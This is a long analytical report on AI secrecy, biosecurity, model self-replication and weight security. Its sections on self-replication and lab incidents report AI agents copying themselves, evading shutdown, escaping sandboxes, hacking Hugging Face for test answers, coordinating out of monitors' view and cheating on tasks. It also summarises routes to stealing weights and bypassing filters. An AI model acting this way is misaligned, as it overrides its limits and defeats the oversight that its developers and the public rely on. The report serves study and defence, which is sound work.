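The team had to decide whom to tell in the meantime. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours was close enough to the problem to be told. Jake Beal, who worked on the repair, said of such people that "there's no point in trying to erect a door behind them". The secrecy was meant to keep the attack from people who had not yet thought of it, so the finding was what Bostrom called an attention hazard.

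*Science* published the study in October 2025 without its most sensitive material. The researchers sorted their data and methods into tiers by hazard and gave them to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit that decides who may see them. This allows other specialists to check the work while keeping the details off the open internet.

Secrecy did more good here than it did for AlphaFold 3. Only a few people had to stay quiet, and they had a specific repair to make. They also didn't try to recall the design tools, which would have been hopeless. But the weak point happened to be software, which companies can update within months. People's immune systems can't be updated that way, a difference discussed in the section on what a delay achieves.

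### Can a chatbot replace laboratory training?

Anyone who gets hold of dangerous DNA still needs laboratory skill. The best direct evidence on whether language models supply it comes from a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave them eight weeks in a laboratory in the summer of 2025 to work on tasks that together resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Half could use the internet but no AI, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off.

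Before the trial, nearly everyone expected AI to make a large difference.

| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completion of the three core tasks, as the researchers had assumed | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| The same, as experts and skilled forecasters had predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| The same, in the trial | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Success at growing cells, the easiest core task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

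Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with AI and five without. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, but the difference could have been due to chance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. People with AI also got further in most of the procedures, even when they did not finish.

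The models often gave wrong answers when a task depended on details of a genetic sequence, and beginners would have had trouble noticing. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, which makes sense for work where people need to see how someone experienced does it. The AI group's opinion of its assistants fell over the weeks.

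So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a moderate benefit. The researchers calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. It also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps together, so success would not have meant that a participant could make a dangerous virus. The result is evidence against the claim that chatbots had already made laboratory training unnecessary in 2025, but the models tested are now well over a year old, and the trial can't settle the question for newer ones.

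The results for computer work are very different. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. The models often did better alone than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty obtaining sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

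The two studies are compatible if language models have mainly removed the need for book knowledge. Manual skill would then be scarcer than knowledge, and a model's score on written questions would overstate how much it helps a beginner in the laboratory. Better video guidance or laboratory robots could change this. National security specialists are more worried than the trial alone would justify. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 of them, in which 70% thought that AI already meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or would do so within two to three years. The specialists were most concerned that AI would help less skilled groups and states.

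Trained scientists are a separate problem because they already have the manual skill. Mythos 5.2 saved expert teams weeks of design work, as the previous section described. Bettelheim and Owens also describe five cases, disclosed by Anthropic in September 2026, in which people had used its models in ways that could support biological weapons. In two of them, researchers wanted help with experiments that make dangerous viruses more harmful. Anthropic did not take the cases as a sign of an imminent attack. But it linked significant research of this kind to hostile states whose researchers "routinely evade our access controls", so keeping a model closed evidently does not keep out everyone its developer wants to exclude.

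Such users may not need a closed model. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), an interview with the molecular biologist Steph Guerra, describes tests of several open-weight language models with abilities comparable to those of frontier models. Her team found that removing their safeguards was cheap and easy.

### Proposals to restrict biological data

If fine-tuning on the missing data undoes a filter, it may be better to guard the data than the model. In February 2026 *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, a policy paper in *Science*, proposed that governments and research funders restrict access to a narrow set of pathogen data. The main concern is data that link a virus's genes to its behaviour, such as how easily it spreads or whether it escapes immunity. A model could learn from such data what makes a virus dangerous, which it could not easily learn from genomes alone.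 The proposal sorts data into five levels, with stricter rules for the more hazardous ones.

The paper takes its model from medicine, where researchers already accept having to apply to see sensitive patient records. Most biological data would stay open, and the restrictions would cover new data, according to the passages quoted in Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026). The paper also asks governments to make sure scientists in poorer countries and institutions keep access.

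This is meant to close a gap in voluntary filtering. Co-author Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University pointed out in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that careful developers currently have to guess which data to exclude, with no expert guidance. Anyone else can then download the excluded data and fine-tune the developer's model on it. Pannu wants legitimate researchers, but not anonymous downloaders, to have access to the data.

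The plan covers only new data, so it offers little protection against what models can learn from data that are already public. Wei and colleagues restored some of Evo 2's missing ability using only public datasets. The plan could protect more if future models need new and expensive laboratory measurements to become much more dangerous. That is plausible, since measurements of what genes do are much scarcer than sequences, but nobody has shown that the existing data are insufficient.

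Restrictions could also slow the response to an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, raises this objection while praising the proposal. Vaccine developers began work in January 2020, within days of the new virus's genome being posted online, and an application process then could have led to more deaths. Any workable system would need a very fast route for emergencies, and impostors would try to use it.

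NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) applies the same thinking to the tools. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes grading tools by risk and checking users of the riskier ones. This could work for a new tool that its makers keep on their own servers. It comes too late for tools whose weights are already public, and the case of AlphaFold 3 suggests that frustrated scientists will soon build an open substitute for anything widely useful.

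### Barriers that do not depend on secrecy

In the RAND interview, Guerra stresses that getting information from a model is one small step in a biological attack. The attacker must also obtain materials, make and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. RAND recommends putting obstacles throughout this process. One is restricting access to information. The others, which an attacker would still face after downloading every open model, are controls on genetic material, early detection of misuse, and a response strong enough to deter an attack.

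The need for laboratory skill is probably the strongest existing barrier against lone amateurs. It does not depend on secrecy, and in the trial by Hong and colleagues it stopped most participants despite their free access to frontier models. But it does not stop professionals, and it may weaken as models and laboratory equipment improve.

DNA screening also works against professionals if they have to buy from a company that screens. Britain, the United States, New Zealand and the European Union have put forward guidance or legislation on it, according to *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era*. Cost has held some countries back, because regulating their own DNA companies puts those companies at a disadvantage. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* presents a free, automated system that also protects customers' trade secrets, and argues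 that such screening could keep credible pandemic agents out of most hands for many years. Small machines that make DNA in the user's own laboratory are a gap, because no company sees the order. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) notes that a 2023 US executive order encouraged manufacturers to check who buys these machines.

Whether screening can keep up with protein design is a harder question, but the evidence so far is fairly reassuring. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues made AI-redesigned versions of harmless proteins in the laboratory. Their results suggest that current design models may not be able to keep a protein working while changing it enough that the repaired screening software misses it. The computer estimates in the original study may therefore have overstated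 the threat.

In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (July 2026), Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues gave four repaired tools a harder test, in which orders contained only short pieces of the redesigned sequences. Two tools handled these orders without changes, and the other two improved after upgrades. But all four still flag sequences largely by their resemblance to known threats, so they would miss a working protein that resembled none of them. Current design models seem mostly unable to produce such proteins.

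*Beyond sequence similarity* therefore argues for software that predicts what a sequence would do, starting with toxins because they are the simplest case. Wittmann and colleagues report that no such software is ready for routine use, and they doubt that a short piece of DNA always contains enough information to show whether it is dangerous. Screeners may also have to consider who the customer is and what else they have ordered.

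## Self-replication: when the model itself is the leak

A designed toxin is harmless until somebody makes it in a laboratory, but a language model is software, so a copy works as well as the original on any computer with suitable hardware. A capable enough model might therefore leak without anyone stealing it, by copying itself off its developer's computers.

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) define self-replication as a running AI system creating, without human help, a separate system that works the same way and stays running. Such a system consists of the model's weights, a program to run them, and an agent program that gives the model its task, carries out the commands it writes and returns the results.

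### What a model would have to do

The table breaks the process into five steps and shows where a closed model differs from an open-weight one.

| Step | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Get money or accounts | Must earn or steal them | The same |
| Get computing power | Must rent or take over machines with powerful processors | The same, though small models need much less |
| Get its own weights | Must get past the developer's security | Can download them |
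| Start a working copy | Must install the weights and the software that runs them | The same |
| Stay in operation | Must avoid shutdown by whoever owns the machines, while the developer hunts for it | Must avoid shutdown by whoever owns the machines |

Secrecy affects the step of self-replication in which a model obtains its own weights. An agent built on a closed model sends its requests to the developer's servers, so a copy of the agent program would still depend on those servers. If an agent that relied on OpenAI's o1 copied itself, OpenAI could stop both the original and the copy by shutting down o1's servers. Pan and colleagues tested open-weight models for this reason.

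### What the tests measured

The most systematic test is RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations of separate skills, such as passing a financial service's identity checks or buying computing power from a cloud provider. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of them. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. The strongest models were good at getting money and computing power but had trouble installing themselves on new machines and keeping their access.

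These tasks are simplified, and in a real attempt a model would have to complete all the steps in order without anyone noticing. A model with a 60% chance at each of four independent steps would complete all four about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). The institute judged that current models were unlikely to succeed in the real world, and it had seen no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to replicate.

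Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the process from start to finish instead. They built agents on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, both with about 70 billion parameters, and told them to replicate themselves on the computer they were using. Llama succeeded in five of ten attempts and Qwen in nine of ten, and neither ever refused. In three of its failed attempts, Llama did not work out what a copy required. In another failed attempt, an agent shut down the program running its own model.

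The researchers also tried two harder versions. In one, they added code that instructed the agent to replicate whenever somebody tried to shut it down. In the other, they asked the agent to copy itself and tell the copy to do the same. Both had successful runs. The first version shows that the agent could escape shutdown, but a person had written the instruction to do so, so it doesn't show that the agent would try on its own.

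The commentary *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line* objects that there were few trials and that the task was easy. The task took about 30 steps of ordinary coding and typing commands, which language models already did well. The commentary also notes that the agents copied their weights and recovered from errors but fell short of METR's standard for autonomous replication and adaptation. A more important limit is that each agent started in the folder that held its own files, on a machine that could run two copies at once, so it did not have to find money, computing power or its weights.

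The Fudan follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), replies that earlier evaluations had tested only parts of the task. RepliBench does test the difficult outside steps separately, whereas the Fudan study joined steps into a full run but left out the difficult ones. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark of five tasks that use common command-line tools, found significant obstacles to persistent self-replication in both open-weight and closed models.

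In May 2026 the security laboratory Palisade Research published a harder test. AI agents had to break into another computer, install a model there and start a working copy that could continue the process. The researchers told the agents which machines to attack but not what weaknesses those machines had. The success rates below come from Palisade's *Language models can autonomously hack and self-replicate* and, for the older Claude model, The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*.

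| Model running the agent | Weights it copied | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | About 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 33% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | Its own | 33% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | Its own | 6–19% |

In the 81% result, which attracted most of the attention, the researchers had Claude install Qwen's weights because it had no access to its own. The figure shows how quickly models had improved at breaking into weakly defended machines and setting up software on them. It doesn't cover obtaining the model's own weights, the one step that a closed model's developer controls. Qwen's 33% is for true self-replication, by a model small enough to run on a single data-centre processor.

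All these tests measure whether a model can replicate when told to. Other researchers have looked at whether agents do it without being asked. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), agents managed services on a cluster of computers, and the testers watched whether heavy demand or scarce resources led them to copy themselves. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) put more than 20 agents in similar situations, some of which included a threat of termination, and found that significant risks of self-replication were common. Starting extra copies of a program is a normal way to handle heavy demand, so this is weaker evidence of a drive to survive than it sounds. It does suggest that a model could begin to replicate simply because copies help with its task.

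### Would the copies last and spread?

These abilities are worrying because they could lead to what METR calls rogue replication. A model escapes, or a person steals or publishes its weights, and copies start running outside anyone's control. They earn money through work or crime and spend it on computing power to run more copies. As they spread across many computers and countries, they become harder to shut down, and a large population could do damage that one copy could not.

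A population of self-replicating models grows only if each copy starts, on average, more than one lasting copy before somebody removes it. Copies that pay for their computing power must also earn more than it costs, which may be hard when customers can buy the same work from a legitimate company.

Palisade's results give some support to the worry. In one run, the smaller Qwen model moved between computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, leaving a working copy in each country. Each successful move took about 50 minutes. The authorities of four countries might have had to cooperate to remove all the copies. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, warned that the world was approaching a point where "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI", as quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*.

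Palisade also built a simulator in which a population started by Claude Opus reached 13,000 copies in twelve hours, which works out to doubling about every 53 minutes. This growth is possible because the simulator assumes an endless supply of vulnerable machines. Palisade describes the figure as an upper limit. Real copies would have to find machines that were both badly defended and powerful enough to run them.

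Outside experts interviewed in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* had further doubts. One agent copied about 119 gigabytes of files, and moving that much data through a monitored network would probably attract attention. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence thought a model as powerful as Mythos could not yet replicate itself, because it needs too much hardware. He was more worried about criminals using AI agents to speed up ordinary break-ins.

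The hardware objection is strong for the largest models but weaker for small ones. CleverHans, a security research site, describes an experimental worm (a program that spreads by itself from computer to computer) built around a language model that runs on one graphics processor. The worm uses the computing power of the machines it takes over, and those too weak to run the model send their questions to stronger ones. For now, though, the models that spread most easily are less capable than the largest ones, which limits what they could do after spreading.

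Copies might also change as they spread. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, tested whether small language models can evolve as living things do, through random changes between generations and selection of the more successful. Selection improved the models, and they adapted to narrow niches. Selection also favoured lower rates of change, and a language model, unlike an organism, can reduce its own rate to zero, which may limit how far it evolves. The experiment shows that such evolution is possible in principle, but because the models were small, it gives little idea of how an escaped frontier model would develop.

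### How self-replication lost its place in the frameworks

According to Pan and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all placed self-replication at the highest level of their risk guidelines in 2024. OpenAI treated self-replication with minimal human instruction as a critical risk, but in April 2025 it downgraded self-replication to a research category. None of Anthropic's current thresholds covers self-replication.

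There is a reasonable case for the change. Copying is a means to harm but does little damage by itself, and *Dive into the Agent Matrix* stresses that a high success rate at replication does not mean a high risk. A company can also argue that a model able to survive in the wild would first show dangerous ability in cyberattack or research, and OpenAI still tracks both.

But the timing was unfortunate, since the success rate in Palisade's test rose from about 5% to 81% in roughly the year after OpenAI's decision. The decision also matters because OpenAI requires protections during development only for "Critical" abilities in the categories it tracks, and a model that can copy itself out first becomes dangerous during development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which explains how the company meets Californian and European rules, does cover loss of control. This partly restores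 coverage of self-replication, but without a separate threshold for it.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype could attack computer systems. It had made the models less likely to refuse such tasks in order to measure their full ability. The test environment gave them no direct internet access, but they got out, entered Hugging Face's production systems and took answers to the test from its database, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July. They also got into four accounts on other services.

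Hugging Face had noticed and stopped the intrusion itself, and investigated it with the help of open models. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published five days before OpenAI's statement, reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence that the intruder had tampered with its public models and datasets.

OpenAI's security team also discovered the unusual activity, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company did not appear to know that its agents had built a message board and worked together on the attack. OpenAI replied that it had always monitored its agents closely, but only in the work it considered riskiest.

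This breach did not involve self-replication. OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test and did not mention any copying of weights in its July statement. But the models left a closed environment and used other people's accounts for their own task, and a model trying to replicate would need to do both.

Restricted release also could not have prevented this incident, because the prototype was only ever meant for internal use. OpenAI afterwards deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access. It also halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which work could safely resume. OpenAI said this caused great cost and delays to its research.

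### The pause from 20 September to 1 October

After July, OpenAI reduced the internet connections available to models in training but kept some for purposes such as logging. In September, a research model used a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

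Nothing suggests that this model was trying to replicate. But a model as fast as Palisade's Qwen agent could move three times in two and a half hours, so a monitor that detects an escape is of limited use if nobody can act on the warning quickly.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models on 20 September and resumed on 1 October. It announced the pause on 25 September, a few hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* also reports that the evaluation company Transluce had seen agents, apparently from OpenAI, try and fail to hack a Department of Education site. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

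OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents attack its own defences. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. They also found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses, and OpenAI reported it to the tool's developers.

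By November OpenAI had made several lasting changes, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes:

- Frontier training runs without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation, and the company's strongest models keep trying to break out.
- OpenAI monitors its frontier models in most internal and external uses, including all internal uses that involve tools.
- A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

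A new central system called Control Room can also stop a job within 35 seconds of receiving the order. Each job needs Control Room's permission to produce more output, so the stop does not depend on the job obeying an instruction. Control Room does not prevent a model from attempting something dangerous, and a person or monitor must still order the stop.

OpenAI also wants written evidence of safety before each major training run continues. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the pause, sets the goal of producing safety cases, structured arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI concedes that these arguments are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for those industries, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

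These measures are more relevant to self-replication than any decision about release. They limit what a model can reach before its developer knows how it will behave. They are recent, and most of the evidence that they work comes from OpenAI.

### What this changes about secrecy

Securing a closed model's weights makes it harder for the model to copy itself out, as well as for people to steal it. The weights of a frontier model are very large, so a developer that limits and monitors the data leaving its network has a good chance of noticing a copy being sent. Many of the protections against human thieves described in the next section would also help prevent self-replication.

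However, a model starts from a better position than most thieves, because it already runs on the developer's computers and staff who use it for practical work give it tools and access. Its position is closer to an employee's than an outside attacker's, and Anthropic's ASL-3 security commitment does not cover sophisticated insiders.

Securing the weights would also fail if a model could rebuild itself without them. Hintze examined one method, distillation, in which a model trains a new one on samples of its own output, and concludes that this remains technically and economically infeasible for large models. A closed model could more easily install an open-weight model, as Claude did in Palisade's test, and perhaps pass on its own instructions. The result would not be a true copy and would probably be less capable, but it would keep running after the developer switched off the original.

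Nobody needs to steal an open-weight model's weights, because anyone can run the model on their own computer and tell it to spread. This concern became less remote in 2026, when Kimi K3 got out of a test environment built by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*. The model, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, rivalled the best American ones on standard tests. It did not try to break into other organisations' systems, and the outside firm that reported the escape did not describe any replication. But Moonshot had already published the weights, so it could not lock the model away as OpenAI had done with its prototype.

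Withholding weights does not protect against a misaligned model that stays inside the company. In 2026, METR studied such "rogue deployments", in which AI agents run inside an AI company without its knowledge or permission. These agents would not need to move the weights out of the company, and they could use far better hardware than they would probably find outside.

A model could copy itself without any wish to survive. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, the likely motive would be to get more computing power, since developers train models to pursue solutions aggressively and extra computing power helps with many problems. METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks, often in elaborate ways. In the Hugging Face breach, models likewise went to extreme lengths to get the answers to a test.

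Keeping such a model secret may even increase the danger. If a developer delays release but keeps using the model internally, it runs for longer where only the developer can monitor it. Outside reviewers can partly make up for this. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes.

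## Can weights be kept from thieves?

A developer that can contain its own model still has to stop people from stealing it. Theft is attractive because the thief skips training, the most expensive part of building a model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report whose security scale the industry now widely uses, cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per 750 words, approximately. Besides the weights and the computing power to run them, a thief needs only the model's architecture (the plan of how its parts fit together), which the thief may be able to infer from the weights.

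RAND limited its study to weights partly because they are easier to protect than the ideas behind a model. Many engineers need to know a model's architecture, and they can memorize it. Hardly anyone needs direct access to the full weights, even if thousands of people use the model every day.

### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and looked for real examples of each kind of attack they described. It identified 38 ways to steal weights and sorted them into nine groups.

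| Group | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Attacking software that the company has not updated |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Using a back door hidden in a security product |
| Bypassing security altogether | 3 | Finding a less protected copy of the weights |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Making a model run malicious code through a prompt |
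| Special access to data or networks | 3 | Reading signals that leak from the hardware |
| Physical access | 7 | Getting past the guards and locks at a data centre |
| Supply chain | 3 | Tampering with equipment the company buys |
| People | 5 | Bribing an employee or getting a spy hired |

Good protection in one group does not make up for a gap in another, and the gap can be in an unlikely place. The breach of the password manager LastPass began when attackers exploited a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. The program's makers had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier. Some attack tools are also cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

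RAND then sorted attackers into five classes, from amateurs to the most capable states, and estimated each class's chance of succeeding by each route against a technology company with only basic security. According to RAND's announcement of the report (2024), an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in the software that trains and runs models, while a highly resourced state would have more than an 80% chance.

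Success in these estimates means getting a step closer to the weights, and a real theft usually takes several steps. But each estimate is for a single operation. If 20 amateurs each had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A company that many people want to rob therefore needs to make each person's chance of success much lower.

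The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but disagreed much more about spying techniques that only a few states use, such as reading leaked signals. War on the Rocks (2025) describes one such attack, which reconstructs the architecture of a small AI model from the power its hardware consumes. RAND judged that eight of the 38 routes are probably closed to the three weaker classes of attacker but open to states. Many of its national security experts said that most of the major state operations they knew of had never become public, so a company that plans its defences around published breaches will underestimate these attackers.

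### What each security level demands

The five security levels match the five classes of attacker. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Whom it should stop | Main additions | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Access controls, login with a second factor, encryption where practical | Not specified |
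| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, logs of all sensitive actions, outside security reviews | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Fewer people with access, software that makes copying hard, approval by several people, an insider threat programme | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading states | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, a ban on devices near the weights | 4 |
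| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, hardware and software only from extremely reliable sources | 8 |

A leading state can carry out more than 100 standard operations a year but gives top priority to only a handful. SL4 requires much more demanding measures, because the company can no longer trust software or general-purpose hardware at critical points. It must build its main protections into special hardware, which may mean changing how it sets up data centres.

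Confidential computing is one of these protections. Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage, but a computer has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing decrypts the weights inside a protected part of the processor, so someone who controls the rest of the machine cannot read them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured it, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for commercial use.

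RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible". A commercial model has to be online for its customers, and no company could use off-the-shelf products to defend an online system against a determined, capable state. RAND recommended developing a device, similar to the hardware modules that protect encryption keys, that would use the weights to answer requests but never release them. RAND's list of SL5 measures excludes any that would need novel research or whose feasibility is unknown, so the remaining work is mainly difficult engineering, probably with help from national security agencies.

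RAND thought companies could make other improvements sooner, within a year: move all copies of the weights onto a few monitored systems, give fewer people access to the weights, and hire outsiders to attack their defences. None of these measures was in wide use in 2024.

### Why size helps the defender

A password is a few bytes long, and a thief can send it out of a network in an instant. The weights of a frontier model are far larger. If a model has a trillion weights and each takes up one byte, the file is one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The time needed to send it depends on the speed of the connection:

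- At 100 megabits a second, 8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours.
- At 1 megabit a second, 8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days.

A developer can limit outgoing data so that stealing its weights takes three months instead of less than a day, which gives its security staff many chances to notice the theft. Anthropic introduced a preliminary version of this limit in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* lists it among more than 100 security controls and describes it as more specific to protecting weights than most of the others.

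Without such a limit, a file's size does little to protect it. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that in 2026 hackers allegedly took about 4 terabytes of data from Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. That is four times the size of the file in the example.

The limit also works only if somebody watches the traffic. RAND notes that most of the long-running intrusions typical of states go undiscovered for years, so a patient intruder could wait out a 93-day transfer. A thief could also halve the time by shrinking the file to half a byte per weight, though this usually makes the model somewhat worse.

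RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and harmless to legitimate work, while others thought they would severely harm that work without stopping thieves. The limits are difficult partly because a model's answers are also outgoing data. One megabit a second carries roughly 20,000 words of plain text a second. That is plenty for a research team's text, though researchers also need to move much larger files. It is very little for a service with millions of users, so a tight limit is easiest to impose on a model the company has not released.

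Limiting network traffic does not stop an employee from copying the weights to a disk. A terabyte fits on a portable drive, and a fast drive could copy it in about 17 minutes. The defences against this are physical and procedural. At SL3, RAND recommends that guards search the premises for unauthorised devices. At SL5, it recommends that nobody be allowed to enter alone or carry out large amounts of data. Anthropic requires two people to authorise access to the weights, which stops a dishonest employee acting alone but not two working together.

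Employees of other companies may also be able to reach the hardware. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* argues that Anthropic's security promise should cover staff at the cloud companies that host its models, such as Amazon and Google, and that Anthropic probably doesn't protect the models against them.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic rate

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments had placed both companies at or slightly below SL3. Daily Sabah, which carries Reuters' summary, attributes the rating to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security. She said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and that this was well below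 what a company needs to defend against China.

If the rating is right, the two companies can probably resist most criminals but not a capable state that makes a serious effort. The rating does not mean that a state has already succeeded. An Israeli account of the story, ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, notes that the *Financial Times* gave no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models.

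According to Proto Thema, Anthropic replied that the industry needed to invest more in defending against state attackers and that companies and government had to work together on this. OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

Anthropic had already admitted much of this. Its August 2026 risk report, summarised in rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes its ASL-3 protections as a defence against criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. The protections do not cover sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic had already excluded in 2025, or states with new methods of attack. Anthropic added that no frontier developer could yet stop those attackers. It listed ten controls on its weights but blacked out its caveats on six of them, so outsiders cannot tell which controls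 are weak.

Despite the similar names, ASL-3 is therefore narrower than RAND's SL3, which includes insider threats. This fits the rating of "at or slightly below" SL3. Anthropic would need to improve its security by at least one level to reach SL4, which it recommends to the whole industry for novel weapons.

*Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* quotes the policy's original reason for excluding state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten other groups with similar resources: the model should not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This is plausible for known biological weapons, since a state can hire its own specialists, but much less plausible for a model that speeds up AI research, which a rival state would badly want.

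*Closing the AI Security Gap* credits OpenAI's Preparedness Framework with a point that most companies' policies omit: a model used only inside the company may need stronger protection than one sold to the public. The unreleased model is often more capable, which makes it a better target. OpenAI's decision to train frontier models without live internet access should also make their weights harder for outsiders to reach.

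Both companies have to improve quickly just to keep up. Anthropic's August report gives three reasons why theft is becoming more likely. The company keeps adding computing power from suppliers whose security varies, attackers are improving faster than defences, and every restriction on ordinary use makes stealing the weights more attractive to the people it shuts out. A stolen copy would come without the customer checks and filters that block them.

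### Leaked weights and unauthorised use

The best-known leak of a language model's weights did not require breaking into the developer's computers. In early 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with researchers who applied for access, and by March the weights were circulating publicly. RAND counts this as an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time. RAND also lists a possible second case, in January 2024, when the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed that a model close to GPT-4's performance had leaked.

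Stable Diffusion had leaked in a similar way in 2022. Once a developer gives outsiders the weights file, the developer's own security does little to protect it, because one careless recipient can expose it.

The restricted release of Anthropic's Mythos Preview failed in a different way in April 2026. Members of a private group on Discord gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. One member worked for a contractor and had valid credentials. The group guessed the model's online address from Anthropic's naming habits. Tom's Hardware reports that the group had learned those habits from the stolen Mercor data. Its members used the model to build simple websites.

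Anthropic's August report describes what appears to be the same incident, with some differences. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets a program use a model. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks without filters to block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and stopped it within 90 minutes. It found that nobody had taken weights or customer data.

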